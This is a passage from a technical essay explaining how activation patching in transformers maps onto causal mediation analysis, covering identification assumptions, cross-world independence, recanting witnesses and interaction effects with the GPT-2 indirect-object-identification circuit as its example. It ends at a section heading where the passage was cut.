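# Activation patching and the identification assumptions of causal mediation analysis

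## Activation patching and the mediation effects it measures

Activation patching is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by how its parts work. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves the value that an internal part computed, inserts that value into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers usually interpret this change as the part's causal contribution to the behaviour.

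Statisticians call this quantity an indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment on an outcome into a part that runs through an intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that doesn't. In the textbook example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. In a patching experiment, the input corresponds to the drug, an internal component to the aspirin, and the network's output to the patient's health. Epidemiologists and statisticians have worked out in some detail which assumptions are needed to estimate an indirect effect, or to interpret it as the effect that runs through the mediator. A neural network satisfies some of these assumptions automatically, but not necessarily all of them.

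### The parts of a transformer

Most patching work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer to the output.

Each layer holds two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between tokens: at each position it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, its attention, and collects information from them in proportion to the weights. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the residual stream. Each reads the stream and adds its own output to it, so that layer ℓ computes

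$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h^i_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

where x is the stream between layers, z is the stream after the attention heads have written to it, and each h is one head. After the last layer the network converts the stream at the final token into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

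The plus signs mean that the stream carries its old contents forward at every step, so information can always get from the input to the output without passing through any particular head. The routes that avoid a component are its bypass, which for an attention head includes the stream itself and the other heads in the same layer.

### One patch, step by step

Patching researchers return most often to an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

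To measure the behaviour, they took the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those other words, and a component that raises every name's logit equally leaves it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference for a second reason, which is that it is close to a linear function of the stream. Components write to the stream by addition, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the total. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the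 starting point. The logit difference can also rise because the wrong name's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

A patch needs a second prompt for contrast. Take "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The first sentence is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. Patching one attention head then goes like this:

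1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save (cache) the output of the head.
2. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and note the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", although neither name now occurs in the text.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, discard the value it has just produced and insert the cached clean one.
4. Let every later layer recompute from the altered stream, and read the logit difference at the end.

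Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the head's clean value, while noising runs the clean prompt and inserts the corrupted value. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary for the behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other. They also point out that a component's clean value depends on earlier computation. The cached value of a head in layer 9 reflects what the first nine layers did with the clean prompt, so patching that head alone can restore the behaviour while every earlier component keeps its corrupted value.

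The two directions can give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with three-name corruptions like the one above. Denoising L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, the largest value of any head. Noising the same head lowered the logit difference by 0.294, which ranked twelfth.

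Both numbers also depend on the corrupted prompt, because patching can only detect components whose values differ between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt had been "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", a name would still have occurred twice. A component that responds only to whether a name is repeated would then have had the same value in both runs, and patching it would have changed nothing.

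### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They sorted these heads into seven classes. In their account, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
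| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find the token that the Previous Token heads marked, and so deliver the same signal as the Duplicate Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last token, read that signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" (the S is for subject) |
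| Name Mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contribute little to the copying normally, and take it over when the Name Movers are out of action |

L9H9 is a Name Mover. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they replaced the output of all three Name Movers with averages over three-name prompts. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble Name Movers.

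They most often used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, whereas path patching inserts the other prompt's value only along chosen routes out of the head.

### Potential outcomes and the four runs

Mediation analysis describes these experiments in the notation of potential outcomes. Let a be the treatment and a' the baseline. Y(a) is the outcome a unit would have under the treatment, and Y(a') is the outcome the same unit would have under the baseline, whichever of the two actually happened. M(a) and M(a') are the corresponding potential values of the mediator.

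One potential value can be nested inside another. Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome under treatment a with the mediator held at the value it would have had under baseline a'. In the drug example, this is the outcome for a treated patient who takes exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. For the network, a is the clean prompt and a' is the corrupted prompt, so Y(a, M(a')) is the output of a noised run, in which the model receives the clean prompt but one head is set to its corrupted value. The two ordinary runs and the two patched runs can be arranged in a table.

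| Prompt | Component's value | Outcome | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | Y(a) | ordinary clean run |
| corrupted | corrupted | Y(a') | ordinary corrupted run |
| corrupted | clean | Y(a', M(a)) | denoising |
| clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a')) | noising |

Every effect discussed in connection with a single patch is a difference between two rows.

- The total effect, TE = Y(a) − Y(a'), is what changing the whole prompt does.
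- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), is the denoising effect.
- The total indirect effect, TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), is the noising effect.
- The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), is what changing the prompt does while the component stays at its corrupted value, so that only the bypass carries the change.

For any network, TE = PDE + TIE, because the noised run cancels when the two effects are added. PIE can replace TIE in this sum only when the two are equal. The difference TIE − PIE is the mediated interaction, the part of the component's effect that depends on what the bypass carries.

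*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a patient for whom the TIE and the PIE differ. The patient takes aspirin if and only if they receive a drug, and the drug works on them only in the presence of aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, and let 1 stand for recovery and 0 for no recovery. Then Y(a) = 1 and Y(a') = 0. If the patient gets the aspirin without the drug, they stay ill, so Y(a', M(a)) = 0 and the PIE is 0. If they get the drug without the aspirin, they also stay ill, so Y(a, M(a')) = 0, which makes the TIE 1 and the PDE 0. Going by the TIE, the drug worked entirely through the aspirin, but going by the PIE, it did not work through the aspirin at all, because the two effects subtract different pairs of the same four outcomes.

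L9H9 departs from equality in the other direction, with a PIE of 2.575 and a TIE of 0.294.

### Where the effects came from, and two meanings of one name

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the usual way to estimate a direct effect in epidemiology, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, attribute the pure direct effect to that paper and note that it is also called the natural direct effect.

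Pearl wanted definitions of direct and indirect effects that would hold in nonlinear systems. A direct effect can be defined by holding the mediator fixed and varying the treatment. An indirect effect can't be defined the same way, because the direct path has no variable to hold fixed. Pearl instead defined the natural indirect effect using a nested outcome, in which the treatment stays at its baseline and the mediator takes the value it would have taken under treatment. In the drug example, this means withholding the drug from every patient and giving each of them the aspirin they would have taken with it.

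Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using it to locate gender bias in GPT-2. Their outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For the prompt "The nurse said that", this ratio was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passed through a given neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is a denoising patch, with "man" as the treatment. They reported effects as proportional changes in the ratio, so their figures are not directly comparable with logit differences. On a related set of sentences, patching ten attention heads of GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144.

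The method spread quickly. In their history of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024, preprint of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*) credit Vig and colleagues with popularising causal methods and with starting the effort to attribute behaviours to particular neurons and heads. Wang and colleagues presented path patching as a generalisation of that work. Others then automated the search for circuits. ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards through the network, looking first for components with a large indirect effect on the output, then for components with a large effect on those, and so on. Other names for the same basic operation include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

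"Natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings in this literature. Pearl uses it for the effect with the treatment held at the baseline (the PIE), as do Vig and colleagues. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the effect with the treatment switched on (the TIE). They take this usage from a 2013 paper by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, and chose it because noising has become more common. So a reader who compares an "NIE" from 2020 with one from 2026 may be comparing denoising with noising. L9H9 ranks as the most important head in the network by one measure and twelfth by the other.

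The term "indirect effect" is even less precise. In the published version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define it as the metric on an ordinary run minus the metric on the same run with the component patched, but don't specify which prompt the run uses. The formula gives the TIE if the prompt is clean and the PIE with its sign reversed if the prompt is corrupted. To avoid this ambiguity, values published as "NIE" are labelled below as PIE or TIE, whichever they are.

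### Computing, identifying and interpreting

In medicine, the hard part is obtaining mediation effects from data at all. The quantity a study sets out to learn is its estimand, which Robins and Richardson define as identified when it can be written as a known function of the distribution of the observed data. Nested outcomes are hard to identify because a study can observe Y(a) and M(a) for a treated patient, but not how much aspirin the same patient would have taken untreated. Giving every patient both treatments in turn does not solve the problem. Robins and Greenland proved that when only the exposure is randomised, direct and indirect effects cannot be separated in such a crossover trial without special assumptions. The trial might reveal both levels of aspirin use, but it never sets a patient's aspirin use to the untreated level while the patient is on the drug.

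A network allows that combination. Vig and colleagues remarked that the causality literature often concentrates on identification, but that they could compute their effects relatively simply because a trained model will produce an outcome for the same sentence under any intervention. If the estimand is the change in logit difference from replacing L9H9's output on one prompt pair, running the patch measures it directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred.

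People seldom limit themselves to that estimand. The question "How much does L9H9 matter?" leaves open whether the rest of the network should be in its clean or its corrupted state, and the experiment cannot determine which to use. A claim like "L9H9 copies the indirect object's name" is broader still, because it describes what the head does with names in general, including in sentences that nobody patched. Wang and colleagues based that claim on evidence other than patching. They checked where the Name Movers attend, and then tested the heads' weights directly. They took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

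## What mediation analysis must assume, and what a fixed network supplies

A patched run directly produces Y(a, M(a')), the outcome under treatment a with the mediator at the value it would have under a'. No study of people contains this combination, so a researcher has to infer it from records in which each patient had one treatment and the mediator value that came with it. The assumptions of mediation analysis are meant to justify that inference. Patching makes several of them unnecessary, but only for a narrow quantity.

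### The assumptions used with human data

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) describes a trial called JOBS II, which randomly invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and gave another 552 a booklet of tips. Its designers expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people back into work. So the workshop invitation is the treatment A, re-employment is the mediator M, and depressive symptoms are the outcome Y. C stands for what the researchers measured beforehand, such as age and earlier depression. To estimate the effect that runs through re-employment, the researchers would normally assume the following.

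1. Consistency: if a person in fact had treatment a, the mediator value on record is M(a), and if they had treatment a and mediator value m, the outcome on record is Y(a, m).
2. Positivity: among people with the same C, both treatments occur, and every mediator value occurs under each treatment. If everyone who went to a workshop found a job, the data would hold nothing about workshop participants without jobs.
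3. No unmeasured treatment-outcome confounding: given C, nothing unrecorded affects both who gets the treatment and how depressed they become.
4. No unmeasured treatment-mediator confounding: given C, nothing unrecorded affects both who gets the treatment and who finds work.
5. No unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding: given C, nothing unrecorded affects both who finds work and how depressed they become. Earlier depression probably does both, which is why the JOBS II researchers measured it and adjusted for it.
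6. No mediator-outcome confounder that the treatment affects. The workshops may have raised people's confidence, and confidence may have helped them to find work and also improved their mood directly.

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021) lists the four confounding assumptions and consistency. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) adds positivity and groups the assumptions into consistency, positivity and conditional independence.

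Randomising the invitations satisfies the treatment-outcome and treatment-mediator assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee the two about the mediator and the outcome, because nobody randomised who found a job. The confidence problem is the harder of the two, since measuring confidence doesn't solve it. The workshops affect employment partly through confidence, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researcher set out to measure, while not adjusting leaves the confounding in.

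Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, compressed most of the list into an assumption they called sequential ignorability. Let t and t' each stand for either treatment value, the same or different. Then

$$\{Y(t',m),\,M(t)\} \perp A \mid C, \qquad Y(t',m) \perp M(t) \mid A=t,\; C$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people who share". In words, the treatment is as good as random among people with the same C, and the mediator is then as good as random among people who share both C and the treatment. Together with positivity, they proved, this is enough to recover the average direct and indirect effects from data. C may contain only variables from before the treatment, so the assumption rules out confounders like confidence. The name is contested. Robins and Richardson objected, as Tchetgen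 Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, report, because "sequential ignorability" already had another meaning in statistics. The older version allowed conditioning on variables that come after the treatment, and under it the proof fails.

### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

The second half of sequential ignorability contains a statement of an unusual kind. When t' and t differ, it relates the outcome a person would have under one treatment to the mediator value the same person would have under the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write the statement on its own as

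$$Y(a,m) \perp M(a') \quad \text{for all } m.$$

It is easiest to see what this does by deriving the standard formula for a nested outcome. Leave C aside for the moment. The average of Y(a, M(a')) is an average over the values that M(a') can take:

$$E[Y(a,M(a'))] = \sum_m E[Y(a,m) \mid M(a')=m]\;P(M(a')=m)$$

That line is only probability theory, but no data bear on its first factor, which concerns people's outcomes under a given their mediator values under a'. Cross-world independence removes the condition and leaves E[Y(a, m)]. The assumptions about confounding, with consistency and positivity, then let the researcher replace each remaining piece with something on record:

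$$E[Y(a,M(a'))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid A=a, M=m]\;P(M=m \mid A=a')$$

This is the mediation formula. It takes the average outcome of treated people at each mediator value and reweights those averages as if the mediator values were as common as they are among the untreated. With covariates, the researcher does this within each level of C and averages the results. To write the two indirect effects compactly, let μ(a, m) be the average outcome among people with treatment a and mediator value m, and let q(a, m) be the share of people with treatment a whose mediator value is m. Subtracting an ordinary average then gives

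$$\mathrm{PIE} = \sum_m \mu(a',m)\,[\,q(a,m) - q(a',m)\,]$$

$$\mathrm{TIE} = \sum_m \mu(a,m)\,[\,q(a,m) - q(a',m)\,]$$

A trial that randomised jobs as well as workshops would still need the cross-world step. It would reveal the average of Y(a, m) for every combination of workshop and job, but not which people would have found work without a workshop. That matters because the size of an indirect effect depends on whether the people whose mediator responds most to the treatment are also the people whose outcome responds most to the mediator, as Steen and Vansteelandt point out. Averages over separate groups of people can't show whether they are. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser conclude that randomisation cannot enforce the mediator half of sequential ignorability, and that researchers have to rely on expert knowledge of the mechanism. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World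 Mixtures* (2026) still describes cross-world ignorability as the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions.

Many applied papers, including one by Rijnhart and colleagues, equate cross-world independence with the absence of confounders that the treatment affects. According to Andrews and Didelez, the two are equivalent only under the causal model Pearl used. In that model, each variable is a fixed function of its causes and its own noise term, the noise terms are independent, and each person keeps the same noise in every hypothetical world. A weaker model due to Robins does not restrict how a person's potential values in different worlds are related, so cross-world independence can fail even when the treatment affects no confounders.

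Andrews and Didelez give the example of knee replacement, where the treatment is the surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A hypothetical genetic marker damages natural knee joints and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, people with the marker walk more slowly. With surgery, the marker no longer affects their walking, since the joint is artificial, but their scars heal badly, which lowers their quality of life. The marker therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life among patients who had the surgery, or among patients who didn't, and every assumption that concerns one treatment at a time holds. Yet the marker links M(0), walking speed without surgery, to Y(1, m), quality of life with it, so the formula for the TIE gives the wrong value. A trial of any size would look exactly the same with or without this problem. No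 such marker is known, though Andrews and Didelez cite evidence that walking speed and scarring each have a genetic component.

One response is to drop the cross-world independence assumption and accept a range for the direct effect. For binary treatment, mediator and outcome, Andrews and Didelez give bounds that hold however badly the assumption fails. The bounds still require that there is no ordinary confounding between mediator and outcome.

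### Worked example: an unseen coin

The smallest case of that ordinary confounding has three recorded variables, A, M and Y, and one hidden variable, U. The treatment A is randomised to 0 or 1, and U is a fair coin toss, also 0 or 1, that nobody records. The mediator M is 1 if A or U is 1, and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y equals U. Steen and Vansteelandt use this structure, a randomised treatment with a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome, for unmeasured confounding.

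Neither A nor M has any effect on Y, so every direct and indirect effect is 0. The researcher, however, sees only A, M and Y. Among untreated people M equals U, and so does Y, which means that M predicts Y perfectly: the average of Y is 1 when M = 1 and 0 when M = 0. Half of the untreated have M = 1, compared with all of the treated. Taking A = 1 as the treatment and A = 0 as the baseline, the mediation formula gives

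$$\mathrm{PIE} = 1\times\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + 0\times\left(0-\tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12.$$

The total effect of A on Y is correctly 0 in the data, so the estimated direct effect is −0.5. A researcher who trusted the formula would conclude that the treatment helps through M and does equal harm by some other route, but both apparent effects are artefacts of the coin.

The assumption that fails is the fifth on the list, about unmeasured confounding of the mediator and the outcome. Cross-world independence holds for the PIE, because M(1) is always 1 and a constant is independent of everything. The bounds don't prevent the error, since for this PIE they shrink to the single value 0.5, which is wrong. The formula can't produce a TIE at all, because it needs the average outcome of treated people with M = 0. No treated people have M = 0, so positivity fails.

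Suppose somebody can see the coin and rerun the system with the same toss. They leave A at 0, set M to the value it would have had under A = 1, and read Y.

| Coin U | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 0, with M set to M(1) | Effect of replacing M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M = 0, Y = 0 | M = 1, Y = 0 | Y = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | M = 1, Y = 1 | M = 1, Y = 1 | Y = 1 | 0 |

This is a denoising patch, and it gives the right answer for each toss and so on average. The experimenter didn't have to adjust for U, or even know that it existed, as long as U stayed the same between the two runs.

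### Why a network can be rerun

A trained network with frozen weights and no random steps (such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training) is a set of known equations. Pearl's causal model assumes that such equations generate the data. For a network, the researcher has the equations, and they contain no noise terms. The only external input is the prompt, which the researcher chooses.

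The same "unit" can therefore be observed in both worlds, with nothing carried over from one to the other. In people, the nearest equivalent is a crossover trial without carryover effects, which Robins and Greenland described as the kind of study needed to check the cross-world assumption.

A fixed network satisfies only some of the assumptions by construction. For one prompt pair, every potential value is a constant, so the independence assumptions hold trivially. Positivity fails, because a head given the clean prompt always takes its clean value and never its corrupted one. A researcher who only observed the network therefore could not evaluate the mediation formula for that pair, but one with full access can get the answer without the formula.

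| Assumption | Status for a patch of one whole component on one prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The patched run produces Y(a, M(a')) by definition, as long as the value inserted is the value saved |
| Positivity | False, but the patch doesn't rely on combinations that occur naturally |
| No treatment-outcome or treatment-mediator confounding | Not needed, because the researcher sets the prompt |
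| No mediator-outcome confounding | Not needed, because the researcher sets the component and leaves the prompt and everything before the component alone |
| No confounder that the treatment affects | False for nearly every component, but not needed |
| Cross-world independence | Not needed, because the researcher runs both worlds |

All of this depends on being able to read and set the network's internal values. A researcher who only records a head's activation over thousands of prompts and correlates it with the output faces the same problem as in a trial with an unmeasured confounder, because any property of the prompts that affects both the head and the output will look like an effect of the head. Sampling can also reintroduce noise, so if the outcome is a randomly drawn token rather than a logit, the researcher has to fix the random seed or average over many draws.

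A network can also be designed to satisfy the mediator-outcome assumption. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network in which every path from the input to the prediction passes through one layer of concept representations, M. Given the input, anything that affects M can therefore affect the prediction only through M. The paper still lists positivity and consistency as separate conditions. An ordinary transformer has no such layer among its heads and MLPs, because each of them can be bypassed.

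Even a perfect patch leaves several questions open. The patched combination may be one that the model never produces on any real input. The result is then still true of the network, but it may not show how the component normally works. Imai and colleagues state a related condition for people, that the outcome must respond to a mediator value in the same way whether someone assigned it or it arose naturally. The two prompts may also differ in more ways than the researcher had in mind. The patch measures the effect of the whole difference through the head, so attributing that effect to "the name" or "the gender" is a further claim with its own confounders. Attributing an effect to a feature or direction inside a component is also a further claim, and there it is less clear what the patch has replaced. Generalizing from one pair of prompts, or a thousand, to other prompts requires an assumption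 about how the researcher chose the pairs. The listed assumptions also don't settle the choice between the PIE and the TIE.

### The recanting witness

The table lists one assumption as false for nearly every component. In transformers, it fails because of the residual stream. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) provides the relevant theory. A path-specific effect is the effect of a treatment along chosen routes only. The other routes are "blocked", meaning that they carry whatever they would have carried under the baseline.

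Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an early AIDS drug. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of AZT on survival with the antibiotics kept at the level they would have had without AZT. Pneumonia must then affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect the antibiotics as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it behaves differently depending on the causal path.

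In general, a variable R other than the treatment is a recanting witness if an open route leads from the treatment to R, and both an open route and a blocked route lead from R to the outcome. If the model contains a recanting witness, no set of experiments determines the path-specific effect, even if the researcher can randomise every variable. Experiments do determine it if there is no recanting witness and no hidden variable affects two of the other variables. The AZT researcher can therefore use experiments to answer the question about painkillers, since headaches have no second route to survival, but not the question about antibiotics.

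The proof uses two imaginary populations. Each has three equally common types of patient and a treatment that changes a binary variable R.

| Patient type | Population 1: R without, then with treatment | Population 2: R without, then with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of patients if they are untreated and for one third if they are treated, so every possible trial gives the same results in both. But the treatment changes R for everybody in the first population and only for patients of the second type in the second population.

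To turn this into a difference in effects, suppose R affects the outcome by two routes, one direct and one through a variable V that copies R. The outcome is 1 if either route carries a 1 or if a fair coin lands on 1. Without treatment, the outcome is 1 for five sixths of patients in either population. Now suppose V responds to the treatment while the direct route stays at baseline. In the first population, every patient has R = 1 in at least one of the two conditions, so at least one route carries a 1 and the outcome is always 1. In the second, the outcome for the third type still depends on the coin, so the rate stays at five sixths. The effect through V is one sixth in the first population and zero in the second, and a researcher could not determine from any trial which population they were studying.

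The paper's appendix attributes the failure solely to the patient's unobserved background, which is a common cause of the two values of R and which the researcher can't hold fixed.

In a transformer, almost every component has a recanting witness upstream of it. For a head in layer 9, the witness is the residual stream entering that layer. The stream depends on the prompt, and it reaches later layers both through the head and directly through the skip connection. A denoising patch gives the head the output it would have had if the stream had carried the clean prompt, while the stream itself still carries the corrupted one. The stream is also a common cause of the head's output and the model's output, and it changes with the prompt, so it is the kind of confounder that the sixth assumption rules out, as confidence is in JOBS II.

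Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream guarantees a witness for every mediator. (The first layer's heads may be an exception, since the stream that enters them is just the prompt in numerical form, and the definition doesn't count the treatment.) They therefore suspect that patching may not isolate what a component contributes, but the theorem alone doesn't support that suspicion. It concerns what researchers can infer when they see each unit in one condition at a time, and the obstacle behind it disappears in a network, where the "background" is a prompt pair that anyone can run again. Their first proposition supports this point by showing that denoising a component gives exactly the path-specific effect with its bypass blocked. The better argument for their worry is that the component and its bypass both respond to the same change in the stream, so the effect of one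 can depend on the state of the other. Such interaction would remain a problem even with perfect identification.

### Separable effects and path patching

Medical researchers cannot rerun the same patient under a different exposure, so some statisticians ask a different question. James Robins, Thomas Richardson and Ilya Shpitser developed an approach that, as Nguyen and colleagues summarize it, splits the exposure into components that affect the outcome through different pathways. The effects of these components are called separable effects.

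Robins and Richardson's earlier example was smoking. Suppose that the nicotine in cigarettes affects the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and that everything else in the smoke affects the heart without changing blood pressure. Let A_M be the nicotine and A_Y the rest. Ordinary smokers have both, and non-smokers have neither. Somebody who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would have A_Y without A_M, and so a smoker's exposure to the rest of the smoke with a non-smoker's blood pressure. Under the two suppositions, their risk is the average of Y(a, M(a')), where a is smoking and a' is not smoking. This doesn't require imagining the same person in two incompatible worlds, because a person could smoke nicotine-free cigarettes in a single world. A trial of such cigarettes could show that the suppositions are false, but no trial can do the same for cross-world independence.

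Path patching looks similar to a separable effect because it sends values from different prompts along different edges of the network, much as a separable effect assigns different treatments to different parts of the exposure. The following analysis of how similar they are is not a published result.

The main difference is that a separable effect divides only the treatment, while path patching can divide any component. When only the treatment is divided, everything after it takes a single value, so the nicotine-free smoker has one blood pressure. In the IOI circuit, a researcher can send an S-Inhibition head's corrupted output to the Name Mover L9H9 and its clean output everywhere else. That head then has two values in the same run, which makes it a recanting witness by design. Avin and colleagues showed that every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that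 blocks only edges leaving the treatment. Separable effects also have that form. Path patching isn't restricted to it, because the researcher can compute both of the head's values on the same prompt pair and doesn't have to infer how they are related.

Language models allow something closer to a nicotine-free cigarette without patching. An IOI prompt has at least two separable parts: which names occur and which of them is repeated. Changing "John gave a drink to" at the end of the sentence to "Mary gave a drink to" changes which name is repeated but keeps the same two names in the text. The model can process the new sentence like any other, so its internal states are certainly natural ones. But to interpret the change in output as the effect through the S-Inhibition heads, a researcher must assume that the repetition affects the output only through those heads, just as Robins and Richardson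 had to assume that nicotine acts only through blood pressure. Researchers can test that assumption with path patching, by sending the altered signal through the S-Inhibition heads alone and checking how much of the change it reproduces. However, the patched run combines activations that no sentence would produce together.

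## Interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Restoring the Name Mover head L9H9 in a corrupted run changes the logit difference almost nine times as much as corrupting it in a clean run. The effects differ because the head's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is different in the two experiments. Statisticians call this dependence interaction, and epidemiologists have ways of separating it from the other parts of an indirect effect.

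### Interaction in medicine

On the additive scale, two causes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Immunoglobulin infusions and plasmapheresis, which filters the blood plasma, each help patients with a certain chronic inflammation of the nerves. The benefits shrink when patients get both, because plasmapheresis removes the immunoglobulin.

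In mediation analysis, the two causes are the treatment and the mediator, and the treatment also changes the mediator. Suppose each of them is either absent (0) or present (1), and write Y(1, 0) for the outcome with the treatment but without the mediator. The additive interaction is then

$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

Tyler VanderWeele used this quantity to split the total effect into four parts. Gao, Li and Luo (2022) review the method in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* before extending it.

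| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | What the treatment does when the mediator is absent |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | Interaction with a mediator that would be present even without the treatment |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | Interaction with a mediator that is present because of the treatment |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | What the change in the mediator does without the treatment |

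If a drug works only in combination with aspirin, its benefit is reference interaction when the patient takes aspirin every day anyway, and mediated interaction when the patient takes aspirin only because the drug causes headaches. VanderWeele's earlier three-way decomposition merges the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction into the pure direct effect (PDE). In both the three-way and four-way decompositions, the total indirect effect (TIE) is the pure indirect effect (PIE) plus the mediated interaction.

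Hilkens and colleagues apply the four-way version to a trial that assigned 130 people with Parkinson's disease to six months of either aerobic exercise or a non-aerobic programme. The mediator was cardiorespiratory fitness, and the outcome was a motor score on which lower is better. Among the 114 patients analysed, aerobic exercise improved the score by 3.8 points. The controlled direct effect was −2.7, so most of the benefit did not depend on fitness. The PIE was −0.8, which is what the gain in fitness would have achieved without the aerobic exercise. The mediated interaction was −0.4, so the gain in fitness helped somewhat more with the exercise than it would have alone. The reference interaction was +0.2, a slight loss from combining the exercise with the fitness that patients would have had anyway. The TIE was therefore −1.2, a third of which was the mediated interaction. These estimates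 are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for each of the four parts includes zero. The analysis also assumes that nothing confounds fitness and motor function, which Hilkens and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

The four-way version needs a reference value for the mediator, and Gao and colleagues describe the choice as arbitrary. When the mediator is aspirin, "no aspirin" is an obvious reference, but an attention head's output is a vector, and no particular vector means that the head is absent. In a patching experiment, the natural reference is the corrupted value M(a'). This choice always makes the reference interaction zero and the controlled direct effect equal to the PDE, which leaves only the three-way decomposition. Wang and colleagues instead replaced heads with their average output. No single prompt produces that average, so, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, such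 an experiment defines neither a PIE nor a mediated interaction.

### The interaction as a difference between two effects

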